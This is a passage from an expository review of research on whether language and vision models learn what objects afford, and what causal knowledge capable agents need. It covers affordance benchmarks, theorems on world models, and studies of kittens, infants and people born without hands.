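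Yang and colleagues also gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, a record of well-chosen experiments instead of letting it run its own. On systems of four variables, its predictions improved from 48% to 90% correct, but its causal account got worse. Causal theory doesn't explain this, because a log of experiments contains the same information whoever reads it. The model apparently used the log to fit the equation it needed and focused less on the rest of the system.

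Letting the models choose their own tests did not make them thorough, either. In the main experiments with four and five variables, they typically stopped after using about half of their permitted experiments, and when they failed, their final theory tended to contradict their own data. Making GPT-5-mini check its theory against its data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%. A model testing a jar for leaks could likewise watch it for only a minute and wrongly conclude that it doesn't leak.

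### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to them. These changes are interventions, such as replacing careful cooks with toddlers.

The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to fetch a burn dressing before a toddler touches the hob. It loses 1 point for fetching the dressing and 10 for being without it after a burn. If the hob is hot with probability p, and touching a hot hob burns with probability q, then fetching the dressing is worthwhile when 10pq > 1. We can estimate q by varying p and noting where the assistant's decision changes. If it starts fetching the dressing at p = 0.1, its decisions fit q =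 1. If it waits until p = 0.2, they fit q = 0.5. Richens and Everitt show that enough questions of this kind recover the whole network of causes that affect the agent's success, exactly for a perfect agent and approximately for a good one.

The theorem holds for almost all decision tasks of the kind studied, in which the agent knows what has changed and its decision doesn't alter the events that the decision is about. Fetching a dressing meets the second condition because it has no effect on the burn, but moving the toddler away would not, because it could prevent the burn.

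Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They consider goals made up of several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and prove that an agent able to achieve enough of these goals must contain a world model. The term has many uses, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Here it means a set of probabilities for what each action will lead to from each state. Offering the agent a choice between two goals shows which one its behaviour treats as more achievable, and a series of such choices gives an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with an error of at most

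√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. For an agent that handles goals of 51 steps perfectly, the estimate of a 20% chance is off by at most 8 percentage points. For a 0.1% chance, the limit is about 0.6 points, which is six times the chance itself. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem while ignoring a rare accident altogether, so the guarantee is weakest for unusual hazards.

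The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of its surroundings, that there are finitely many states, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. A kitchen violates most of these conditions. For example, an agent cannot undo a burn or a smashed jar. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception, because they can act perfectly without such a world model.

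A world model in this sense can also leave out some causes. Suppose a hob has a warning lamp that is always on when the hob is hot. An agent can plan well around the hob without knowing whether the heat switches on the lamp or the lamp heats the hob. The difference matters once somebody removes the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changes like this takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in unchanged surroundings.

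Both proofs apply however the agent was trained, so they don't show that it must have learned by acting. Richens and colleagues trained an agent on records of random actions in a small artificial world, and could still recover a fairly accurate world model from its choices. The proofs also don't show that existing models contain the right causal knowledge, since a good benchmark score falls far short of showing that a model performs well under every relevant change.

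They do show that an agent can't be reliable under such a wide range of changes without the causal knowledge, and Richens and Everitt add that it can't acquire this knowledge if its training data don't determine it. So however long an agent trains on the ceramic-hob clips alone, it will stay unreliable around toddlers until it learns from another source when the hobs were hot or what happens to people who touch them without checking.

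## Whether language and vision models lack knowledge of use or fail to apply it

Psychologists tested what text alone can teach about use long before large language models existed. In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (2000), Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson wrote 18 short scenarios in which someone chooses an object for a task. In one, Erik needs to dry his feet after wading in a lake, and he uses his shirt, his glasses or his towel, depending on the version. People rated unusual but workable choices, such as the shirt, as more sensible than choices that could not work, such as the glasses.

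Glenberg and Robertson compared these ratings with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an early program that described each word by the texts in which it appeared. By LSA's measure, the shirt and the glasses were equally unrelated to the rest of the scenario. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that people understand such sentences using something that word statistics don't capture. The experiment shows that people can tell apart some cases that this early program could not. It doesn't show how often word statistics fail, because Glenberg and Robertson had picked scenarios in which LSA's scores wouldn't differ.

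Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave the same scenarios to three neural language models. They measured each model's surprisal at the object (−log p, the quantity language models are trained to minimize). A model that has learned that glasses won't dry feet should assign higher surprisal to "glasses" than to "shirt". BERT and RoBERTa showed no reliable difference of this kind across the scenarios, but GPT-3, which was about 500 times their size, did.

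The researchers also collected new ratings from 123 people. Whether the action would work explained 34% of the variation in these ratings, while GPT-3's surprisal explained 13%.

GPT-3 had learned something about unusual uses from text, without pictures or a body, but its predictions captured much less than people know. Surprisal may understate what it had learned, because it measures how likely a writer is to mention glasses at that point, and nobody asked the model whether glasses would work. The missing information may also have more to do with perception than with action. Jones and colleagues cite an earlier project that added people's judgements of how things look and feel to word statistics. The combination ranked the three kinds of object in the same order as people do.

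GPT-3 dates from 2020. Running the original scenarios on a current model would not settle much, because the model may have trained on published papers that quote some of them.

A model can score low on any test like this for several reasons. Suppose a VLM is shown a photograph of a cracked jar and answers that the jar would hold soup overnight. It may never have learned that cracks leak, in which case it needs more experience of leaks, whether its own or somebody else's. Or it may have missed the crack and need better vision, or taken the question to be about jars in general and need a clearer question. Only the first problem, missing knowledge, bears on whether a model has to act to learn what things are for, and most tests of affordances don't separate it from the others.

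### How much a word involves the body

If people learn what things are for by acting, models that have never acted should know least about movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, which compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

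The human ratings came from two existing surveys. One covered qualities such as size, emotional tone and how easy a thing is to picture. In the other, people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses and through movements of five parts of the body. For example, they rated how much they experience a flower by smelling and how much by moving their torso.

For each feature, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less closely than people agreed with one another. Each case in the table is one model's ratings of one feature.

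| Kind of feature | Cases | Cases with no evidence that the model agreed less closely |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six sensory and motor successes. Xu and colleagues also compared the overall pattern of similarities between words. OpenAI's models differed most from people on movement, while Google's did about equally badly on movement and the senses.

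Pictures seem to have helped GPT-4, which improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features, including touch, that people link most closely with sight. But the two models differ in many other ways, so pictures may not be the reason.

OpenAI's models did worse on movement than on the senses, as an ecological psychologist would predict. Xu and colleagues also offer another explanation, that people write less about movement than about how things look or sound. And the ratings measure how much people's bodies are involved with a thing, not what the thing can do. A model could underrate how much legs are involved in "ladder" and still know that a rotten rung is dangerous. The study is therefore good evidence that these four models knew little about bodily experience, but weak evidence that they knew little about use.

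More recent models' ratings are closer to people's, but the gap reappears when researchers ask in another way. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models rated nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two groups of people would reach about 0.87.

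In an earlier experiment, the same models were asked what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The kinds of answer they gave correlated with people's at 0.38 at most, whereas groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. On the 93 words that appeared in both tests, the models reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing.

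The models evidently had information that they didn't use until a question required it. Justice is a very different concept from soup, and a list can differ from most people's without being wrong. But someone who had seen only the lists could easily have concluded that the models lacked the knowledge.

### Places to sit and ways to walk

Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of people and models on affordances in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*. They took 40 unpublished photographs of ordinary places and collected descriptions from 2,043 people and 18 VLMs. The 15 tasks fell into five groups: general knowledge, affordances, sensory experience, emotional response and predicting change. The affordance tasks were to list what one might do in the scene, tell a blind person how to walk through it, and say where one might sit to rest.

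Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers measured how close the models' answers were to people's. Software turned each description into a vector. The distance between two descriptions was the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. For each photograph and task, the score was

HCD = (d − L) / (U − L)

HCD stands for human-calibrated cosine distance, and d is the median distance between the model's descriptions and people's. L is the typical distance between one person's description and the average of everyone else's. U is a high value for the distance between people's descriptions of different photographs. A score of 0 means that the model's descriptions are as close to people's as people's are to one another, and a score of 1 means that they are about as far away as if the model had described a different photograph. A negative score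 means that the model's descriptions are closer to the average human description than a typical person's are.

On affordance tasks, the models scored about 0.18 worse than their average on the other four groups. They scored above 1 in 6.2% of affordance cases, compared with 1.2% of general knowledge cases. When given the same instructions as people, the models did almost as badly on sensory tasks as on affordance tasks. But instructions rewritten to draw out more human-like answers improved the sensory scores by 0.27 and had no detectable effect on the affordance scores.

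Rosenberg and colleagues tested six explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts left little room for an answer | The length of prompts in each group of tasks | No reliable difference between groups |
| The models were less sure about affordances | Words such as "maybe" and "possibly" | No more hedging than in other groups |
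| The models gave stock answers | How often scores fell below 0 | 13.8% of cases, against 14.0% for general knowledge |
| The models misjudged space in photographs | Written descriptions with distances, in place of the photographs | The average score worsened from 0.16 to 0.22 |
| The models did not place themselves in the scene | An added line saying that the viewer stands where the camera is | Some improvement, mainly on sitting |
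| Captions contain little about affordances | 24 million image captions and a set of how-to articles | Slightly fewer affordance words in captions, and far less use of "you" |

The test with written descriptions is the most interesting because the researchers also gave the descriptions to people. They scored 0.11 without seeing the photographs, so the text contained most of what they needed. Rosenberg and colleagues infer that poor visual perception is not what holds the models back. But the six models in this test, the newest from each developer, had scored 0.16 with the photographs. That is not much worse than people working from text alone, and it seems weak evidence of deep misunderstanding.

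The caption study tests the Gricean argument that people leave out what everyone knows. Captions mention a path through a forest but seldom mention that someone could walk along it. The words "you" and "your" accompanied affordance terms more often in the how-to articles than in the captions, by more than 90 percentage points. But VLMs also learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text, including instructions. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves doubt that sparse captions could explain the whole gap.

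A larger problem is that HCD measures how closely an answer resembles human answers, not whether it is correct. If most people shown a photograph of a church say they would sit on a chair, a model that also suggests the altar steps is correct, since the steps would hold a person, but its answer is further from the average. The models wrote about four times as many words as people did, which gave them more chances to differ in this way. They were equally wordy on every group of tasks, so length alone can't explain the extra distance on affordances. Nobody checked whether a blind person following a model's directions would have come to harm.

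Newer models did better on the sensory and emotional tasks but showed no reliable improvement on affordances. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that more of the same training won't help. However, the estimated change for affordances was positive, and its margin of error only just included zero. The newest models tested were from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, so the study doesn't cover later models.

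Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that understanding what a place allows may require three-dimensional experience from an agent's point of view. Telling a model where it is standing helps, which fits that idea but also suggests that the wording of the question was part of the problem. A model may need to be told that it is the one who needs to sit down, which people assume without being told.

### The camera and its button

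A smaller experiment shows how easily an unclear question can make a model look ignorant. In *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, Sattigeri (2026) showed eight VLMs computer-generated images of 19 objects with moving parts, such as a camera, a safe and a refrigerator. The models had to choose the motion a robot should apply from five labels, including "push" and "pull". For eight of the objects, Sattigeri was scoring the motion for a button, so the right answer was "push". The models gave that answer once in 64 attempts at those objects.

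The models' answers suggest that these errors did not come from a gap in their knowledge. For the camera, they had explained how to pick it up. For the printer and the other objects, they had also chosen a part other than the button, such as a sheet of paper or the edge of a lid. Sattigeri then repeated the test, this time naming the part in the question.

| Model | Correct out of 19 when the model chose the part | Correct out of 19 when the question named it |
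|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3 | 14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 17 |
| Always answering "pull" | 10 | 10 |

The models' accuracy rose from 0.158–0.474 to 0.684–0.947. Before the change, every model did worse than a program that always answered "pull", and afterwards every model did better than it. Seven of the eight models answered "push" for all eight buttons, and the other missed one. When Sattigeri asked for a prose description, with no labels to choose from, the models described pressing for at least six of the eight buttons.

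So the models knew what buttons are for. Sattigeri attributes the failures to poor part grounding, meaning the models didn't find the part that mattered for the action. A second test gives this explanation some support. When asked to point to where a robot should grasp, only three of the eight models did clearly better than choosing the middle of the picture on photographs of tools, and none did on the computer-generated objects. Tang and colleagues had found GPT-4o similarly weak at picking out exact pixels.

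For the camera, though, "poor part grounding" seems harsh. Someone handed a camera and asked what to do with it may well pick it up. The button matters only for taking a photograph, and the question didn't include that goal. Sattigeri agrees that the models' reading was reasonable. A test to separate the two explanations would have to state the purpose without naming the part, for example by asking what motion would take a photograph. If the models then chose the button, the problem was the wording of the original question.

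Naming a part also reveals much about its use, since a button is by definition something to press. A model could have answered from the word "button" alone, as GPT-5 seems to have done with the names of parts on *GroundBench*. Sattigeri therefore treats the higher scores as the most that a perfect part detector could offer. The scores show that models know the usual action for a familiar part, but not that they could tell a working button from a jammed one.

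Sattigeri reports other limits. Nineteen objects are too few to rank the models, and scores shifted a little when an earlier version of the prompt asked for extra details. Two of the measurements were also flawed at first. A rule for labelling the correct actions gave the wrong answer for 4 of the 19 objects, and the original pointing test was so lenient that always naming the middle of the picture scored 0.929 on the photographs, because nearly every object was in the middle.

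This is still the clearest evidence that a model can score poorly on affordances despite having the relevant knowledge, because the effect is large and consistent. It also makes other low scores harder to interpret. Sattigeri cites ManipBench, a 2025 benchmark on which 33 versions of VLMs averaged 0.396 on handling objects with moving parts, while people scored about 0.99. We can't tell from that average how many of the mistakes came from choosing the wrong part.

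### Unusual uses and very low scores

Ordinary uses are easy for a model because it can learn them as habits. Two benchmarks from 2025 test uses that depend on circumstances. Models score very poorly on both, partly because of how each test works.

*Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents A4Bench, a set of 2,000 questions about pictures. 718 of them concern affordances that mislead or vary. For example, a cushion may look like a fire hydrant, concrete can bear a walker only after it has cured, and a pushchair seats an infant but not an adult. The best of 17 models, Gemini 2.0 Pro, got 18.05% of all the questions exactly right, while people scored between 81.25% and 85.34%.

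Most questions offer several statements, and a model has to select every correct one without knowing how many are correct. One example shows a compass, and the options include finding direction, navigating in the wild and being a small device that works by the Earth's magnetic field. All three are true of a compass, but the third describes how it works, not what it is for. If the answer key includes all three, a model that selected only the two uses would get no credit.

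Wang and colleagues' other measures suggest that this happened often. Gemini 2.0 Pro was right about 68% of the options it selected, but it found only 39% of the correct options, whereas random guessing would have found 58%. The models apparently selected too few options, perhaps because they expected only one to be correct. People coped with the same instructions, so the models did fail at something, but they may only have misunderstood a convention of multiple-choice tests.

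Wang and colleagues also had experts revise the questions until a model got them wrong, much as Glenberg and Robertson had picked scenarios that LSA could not tell apart. A benchmark built this way is useful for finding mistakes, but its average score exaggerates how often a model would make them elsewhere.

The differences between kinds of question are more informative, since all the models faced the same format. The models did particularly badly when the answer depended on who was acting. Gemini 2.0 Pro got 4.4% of these questions right, compared with 18.3% of questions about daily life, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 12.3%. People scored at least 76%. This is the best evidence in A4Bench of a real weakness, and it concerns the relation between object and agent that Gibson's definition is based on. The models may have assumed an average adult unless something forced them to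 consider anyone else.

*PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) splits what a robot has to know into properties, affordances and constraints. Properties include weight and hardness, and a constraint is anything that would stop an action from working. For example, one photograph shows an upturned plate, and the question is whether food would stay on it. The table gives the best average score for each kind of question.

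| Kind of question | Best model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% |
| At least one listed affordance | Llama 4 Scout | 40.9% |
| Constraints | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% |

When the researchers required every listed affordance, nearly all the scores fell to about zero. But a single annotator had drawn up the list for each type of object, and each list had at most three uses. The list for a chair was sitting on it, climbing on it and putting things on it. A model that suggested wedging a door shut with the chair would get no credit for that.

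Some of the individual scores are implausibly low. GPT-4.1 failed to name a single listed use for any item of luggage or clothing, and it is hard to believe that it doesn't know what a bag is for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0% on questions about colour for one set of photographs and 50.2% for another. These were multiple-choice questions, so even a model that couldn't see colour would have got some right by chance. A score of exactly zero suggests another cause, such as answers in a form that the scoring didn't accept. These particular scores are therefore very weak evidence of the gaps in physical understanding that Gundawar and colleagues infer from such results.

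The questions about constraints include a better test, because the researchers photographed the same simulated scenes from different angles. In ten scenes, a robot couldn't simply pick up a block because another block was resting on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro got nine of these right from the front and three from the robot's viewpoint. The camera angle can't have changed the model's knowledge of what happens when someone removes a tower's bottom block, so most of those errors must come from failing to see how the blocks were arranged.

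In another ten scenes, one object was the wrong shape or size to rest on another. No model got more than two right from any angle. The models may well lack the knowledge here, or at least the ability to combine a rule about support with the shapes in the scene.

### Newer models and objects without names

The models in A4Bench and PAC Bench date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced nearly all of them, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Sattigeri's results cover the most recent models, up to Claude Fable 5, which handled ordinary parts well once it was clear which part was meant.

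Siva and colleagues, whose system A4D sorts objects by what they enable, measured GPT-5.4's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about each affordance. The model was right 92.3% of the time about whether an object could be opened, and 79.5% of the time about whether it could contain things. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the container score to 74.4%. So a plain yes-or-no question doesn't remove every error, even about containers.

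GPT-5.4 did worst on whether an object was "movable", at 61.5%. This may be due more to the ambiguity of the word than to the model. Two adults can move a sofa that a toddler can't, and the label doesn't specify who is moving it. A4D scored 94.9% after training on the researchers' own labels, from which it would have learned which objects they counted as movable.

All of these tests show or tell the model what the object is, so it can recall what such things are usually for. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes that help by turning the test into a game of Twenty Questions. The model gets eight possible uses, one of which belongs to a hidden object. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface before it has to choose the use, but it never learns the object's name. To succeed, it needs to know which physical properties a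 use requires, such as a sharp, rigid edge for cutting.

The researchers tested 15 language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 1,009 games with 454 objects. The best model won 45.9% of its games, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. People did about 20 percentage points better than the best model, but still lost roughly a third of their games.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much each question narrowed the choice. After each answer, they counted how many example objects for each use still fitted everything the model had heard, and turned the counts into probabilities. The information gained from question t was

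IGₜ = Σₐ bₜ(a) log₂(bₜ(a) / bₜ₋₁(a))

where bₜ(a) is the probability of use a after the answer. If eight uses start out equally likely and an answer leaves four equally likely, the question has gained one bit of information. The models kept asking questions that gained little, particularly later in the game. A simple program that always asked the question expected to narrow the choice most won 51.2% of its games, in fewer than five questions on average. It had a set of example objects to consult, so it wasn't playing on equal terms, but the comparison suggests that the models lost some games by asking badly.

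The program also lost nearly half its games, so poor questions can't be the whole explanation. To see whether the models lacked the right rules, the researchers had a small language model, Qwen3-14B, use facts from common-sense databases to write the physical conditions for each action. A rule might require a part that is both metal and pointed. Adding the relevant rules to the prompt raised openly available models' scores by up to 15.2 percentage points.

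Those models could therefore use a statement of what an action requires, but hadn't produced or applied one on their own during the game. The databases may also have supplied some facts the models lacked. Either way, the improvement came from written rules, without anyone handling an object.

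## What people and animals know about actions they have never performed

In the early 1960s, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested what acting adds to learning by raising kittens in pairs and showing both the same things, but letting only one choose how to move. Researchers can't do this with children, so studies of people mostly have to rely on differences that nobody arranged, such as being born without hands or sight.

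### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

In *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (1963), Held and Hein describe kittens that lived in the dark except for three hours a day in a small carousel. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of a bar that turned on a central post. The other rode in a box at the opposite end with its feet off the floor, and a linkage turned the box whenever the walking kitten turned. Both kittens saw much the same scene, but only the walking kitten controlled what they saw.

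Held and Hein then tested whether each kitten stretched out its paws when lowered towards a surface. They also put it on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a floor just beneath one half and far below the other. The walkers stepped off onto the shallow side. The riders showed no sign of telling the two sides apart, but they passed after two days of moving freely in the light.

The tests measured how the kittens steered their legs. A rider that stepped onto the deep side may not have seen the drop, or may have seen it but never learned to use its sight to guide its steps.

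In a 1970 follow-up study by Hein and colleagues, a kitten had one eye open while it walked and the other while it was a passenger. It later passed both tests with the first eye and failed both with the second. A general fear of moving can't explain this, because the same animal passed and failed. Walking probably hadn't taught the kitten a concept of a dangerous drop either, since it should be able to use such a concept with either eye. The kitten seems to have learned how its steps changed the view through one eye, which resembles what V-JEPA 2's action predictor learned from 62 hours of robot recordings.

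Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk, who had developed the visual cliff with Eleanor Gibson, reported with colleagues that kittens didn't need to walk if they had something interesting to watch. Kittens that had watched toy cars race around a track later told the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side. Kittens that had spent a similar time in the light with less to interest them did not. Held and Hein's riders may have failed because they had stopped paying attention.

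Held's experiments with adults had a similar history. People who wore prisms that shifted their view to one side learned to correct for the shift if they walked about, but not if somebody pushed them in a wheelchair. Later experimenters found that people could adapt without moving themselves, and by the late 1970s most researchers in the field thought self-produced movement was helpful but not essential. Although James Gibson's idea of affordances inspired much of the case for learning by acting, he had already thought that passive head movements should be enough to pick up the relevant information. His wife, Eleanor Gibson, gave the animal's own exploration a larger role and cited the kittens in support.

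Learning by acting can also be narrow. The psychologist Karen Adolph found that babies who have learned to stop at a risky edge while crawling don't automatically stop there once they can walk. They have to learn again which drops are too big. Their experience of crawling had not given them a concept of a hazard that they could apply to walking.

### Babies in sticky mittens

Most three-month-old babies can't yet pick things up. In 2002, Amy Needham and colleagues gave babies of this age mittens and toys that stuck together with Velcro, so that a clumsy swipe was enough to pick up a toy.

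Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, tested whether this changed how babies saw other people. Each baby watched someone repeatedly reach for one of two toys until the baby lost interest. The researchers then swapped the toys' positions, and the person reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. A baby who looked longer when the person reached for the other toy had apparently noticed what the person was reaching for before. Babies who had just worn the mittens did look longer at that reach, but babies who watched the reaching before wearing them did not.

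Gerson and Woodward (2014), in *Learning from their own actions*, added a comparison much like the one in the kitten carousel experiment. Thirty babies used the mittens and thirty watched somebody else use them. Only the babies who had used the mittens became sensitive to the goal of a reach. In a second experiment, however, the benefit didn't carry over to a new context.

The evidence for other effects of the mittens is weaker. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reviewed the 17 studies that followed the first one. It concluded that the training helps babies interpret other people's actions, but that results on their own reaching and on visual attention were too mixed to support firm conclusions. *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect on reaching again, following a plan registered in advance. For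 two weeks, parents of 96 three-month-olds in Sweden gave them daily practice with the mittens, gave them daily demonstrations to watch, or did neither. The mittens did not improve the babies' reaching.

The Velcro itself may not matter. *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens* compared 24 babies who trained with one kind of mitten or the other to 13 who had no training. By the sixteenth day, only the babies with non-sticky mittens touched the toy while looking at it significantly more often than the untrained babies did. *bare fingers but no obvious influence of prickly velcro* (2015), a reply to critics by the same researchers, reported that babies in the sticky group reached better the more their fingers touched the toy, but how often the toy stuck made no difference.

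These doubts concern reaching, so the finding about other people's goals may still hold. But babies can understand something about reaching without having practised it. In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (2019), Liu, Brooks and Spelke showed three-month-olds a hand that took either a direct route to an object or a needlessly long one. When the hand simply picked the object up, the babies showed no clear preference. When the object changed as soon as the hand touched it, they looked longer at the indirect reach, as if it needed explaining. A short gap between the touch and the change removed the difference.

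So the mittens may work partly by making it obvious that hands have effects, and a clear demonstration can sometimes do the same. That would fit the result with Walk's kittens, which needed something interesting to look at more than they needed to walk. It doesn't explain why Gerson and Woodward's observers learned less than the babies who acted, unless three-month-olds find it dull to watch an adult move toys around.

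### What babies expect of containers

Babies have expectations about containers before they can do much with them. Hespos and Baillargeon (2001), in *Reasoning about containment events in very young infants*, tested babies as young as two and a half months. The babies looked longer when an object appeared to go down into a container through its closed top than when it went into an open container. In another scene, an object went into a container, but when the container slid away, the object was standing behind the spot where the container had been. Babies looked longer at this than when the object had gone behind the container in the first place.

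A colander lets water through and a bowl doesn't, and babies seem to know something about this difference by five months. In *Five-Month-Old Infants Have General Knowledge of How Nonsolid Substances Behave and Interact* (2016), Hespos, Ferry and colleagues showed babies either water or a solid that looked like it. The babies expected the water to pass through a grid and the solid to stay on top. They also had correct expectations about grainy substances, which they had probably seen less often.

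This knowledge is patchy, though. In a second study from 2001, Hespos and Baillargeon lowered a tall object until it almost disappeared behind a short container. Babies of four and a half months looked longer at this impossible event than at a possible one. When the object almost disappeared inside the container, babies didn't look longer until they were about seven and a half months old. They apparently learn that an object's height matters behind a container months before they learn that it matters inside one.

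Watching can fill such gaps. Babies normally don't notice until about twelve months that a short cover shouldn't completely hide a tall object. Wang and Baillargeon (2008) showed nine-month-olds a few tall and short covers coming down over an object, so the babies could see that the tall ones hid all of it and the short ones only part. After that, the nine-month-olds also noticed when a short cover seemed to hide all of a tall object, even though they hadn't touched any of the covers they were shown.

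Looking time is an indirect measure of what a baby expects. A baby who looks longer at one of two events has noticed a difference between them, but may simply find that one more interesting. Five-month-olds have also drunk milk, dribbled it and splashed in the bath, so they haven't learned about liquids only by watching. Still, the studies show that babies can predict some of what containers do long before they can fill or carry one.

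### People born without hands

People born without hands have never held a hammer by hand, but they have seen others do it thousands of times. *Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex* (Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2017) studied five such people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The participants looked at pictures of hands, feet, tools, and large objects that people don't pick up, such as refrigerators.

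In people with hands, one area of the visual cortex responds strongly to both hands and tools, even though they look nothing alike. Medical Xpress' *Getting a handle on brain organization* (2017) reports that four of five people born without hands had the same overlap, which suggests that it can develop without seeing one's own hands use tools. In two of the five, responses to feet also overlapped with responses to tools, perhaps because they used their feet for everyday tasks. But one person with hands had that overlap too, and Striem-Amit, one of the researchers, said the team couldn't draw robust conclusions from it.

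About hands, however, Harvard Gazette's *How the brain handles tools* (2017) quotes Caramazza as saying that the role of experience seems "rather minor" compared with what evolution has determined. The participants' brains could instead have linked hands with tools because they had always seen other people use tools with their hands. Striem-Amit has suggested scanning the spouses and relatives of people born without hands, who have often seen somebody use tools with their feet but haven't done it themselves. A foot-tool overlap in their brains would suggest that watching had produced it.

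Other parts of the brain do differ in people born without hands. In the primary sensorimotor cortex, which controls movement and receives touch signals, the area that normally serves the hand responds to other body parts. These are mostly parts whose own brain areas are next to the hand area, and not the feet, which these people use in place of hands. Areas that plan movement look more typical. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities* reports a 2025 study in which the areas normally involved in using tools by hand were active when people born without hands used tools with their feet.

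People without hands also show typical brain responses when they watch other people's actions. In *Large-scale organization of the hand action observation network*, Vannuscorps, Wurm and colleagues showed five people born without hands films of somebody opening and closing doors and bins. They trained a program to tell opening from closing using brain activity recorded during one set of films, such as those of bins, and tested it on the other. For hand actions, this worked in the same network of brain areas as in people with hands. *Decoding tool actions regardless of the observed acting body part* reports that watching people use tools produced responses that were shared between films of hand use and foot use, and that these shared responses were similar in 18 people with hands and seven without.

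Brain scans can show that a person's brain groups hands with tools, but researchers have to ask the person to find out whether they know what a tin opener is for.

### Recognising actions from mime and from dots

*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) tested a theory that people recognise an action by mentally imitating it. On this theory, seeing somebody play a guitar triggers the commands that would move the viewer's own hands in the same way, and the viewer recognises what those commands would do. If this is right, somebody born without arms should find arm actions harder to recognise, because they have no such commands.

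The researchers compared eight people born without typical arms with 27 people who had them. In the first experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as cutting with scissors, without any objects. Participants saw the first third of a second of each action, then slightly longer clips, up to about two and a half seconds, and guessed the action after each one. The second experiment showed an actor only as 12 moving dots, which marked joints such as the elbows and knees. The third showed the arm actions from the second experiment mimed on ordinary video.

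| Task | People born without typical arms | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Mimed actions: typical number of versions needed, out of 14 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Arm actions shown as dots: typical score out of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions shown as dots: typical score out of 20 | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions on ordinary video: average score out of 20 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The two rows for dots leave out one participant who also had no legs. She did worse than the comparison group on both arm and leg actions, which fits the idea that having the relevant limbs helps with dots.

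Participants without arms therefore didn't need to see more of a mimed action than anybody else to recognise it, but they had more trouble when most of the picture was missing and only dots showed the movement. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that people use silent imitation as a backup when they can't recognise a movement straight away. Copying it in their head would keep it in memory longer, as repeating a telephone number does, and give them time to work it out. The group difference emerged only when the study grew, and two of the first five participants had seemed to manage the dots well.

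Of the eight participants, one had typical hands attached just below the shoulders, and two had hands with fewer fingers than usual. So the study tests the effect of missing or very unusual arms, and some participants may have had more experience gripping things than the phrase "born without upper limbs" suggests.

Recognising a mime also requires knowledge of tools as well as movement, because someone who sees two fingers open and close and answers "cutting with scissors" has to infer the missing scissors. This is some evidence that the participants knew how people use these tools, whether or not they had ever used them that way themselves.

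### Left hand or right hand?

Experience matters more in a task about hands themselves. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of hands in easy and awkward positions and asked whether each was a left or a right hand. They tested 17 people born with one hand, 16 who had lost a hand as adults or in their late teens, and 21 with two hands.

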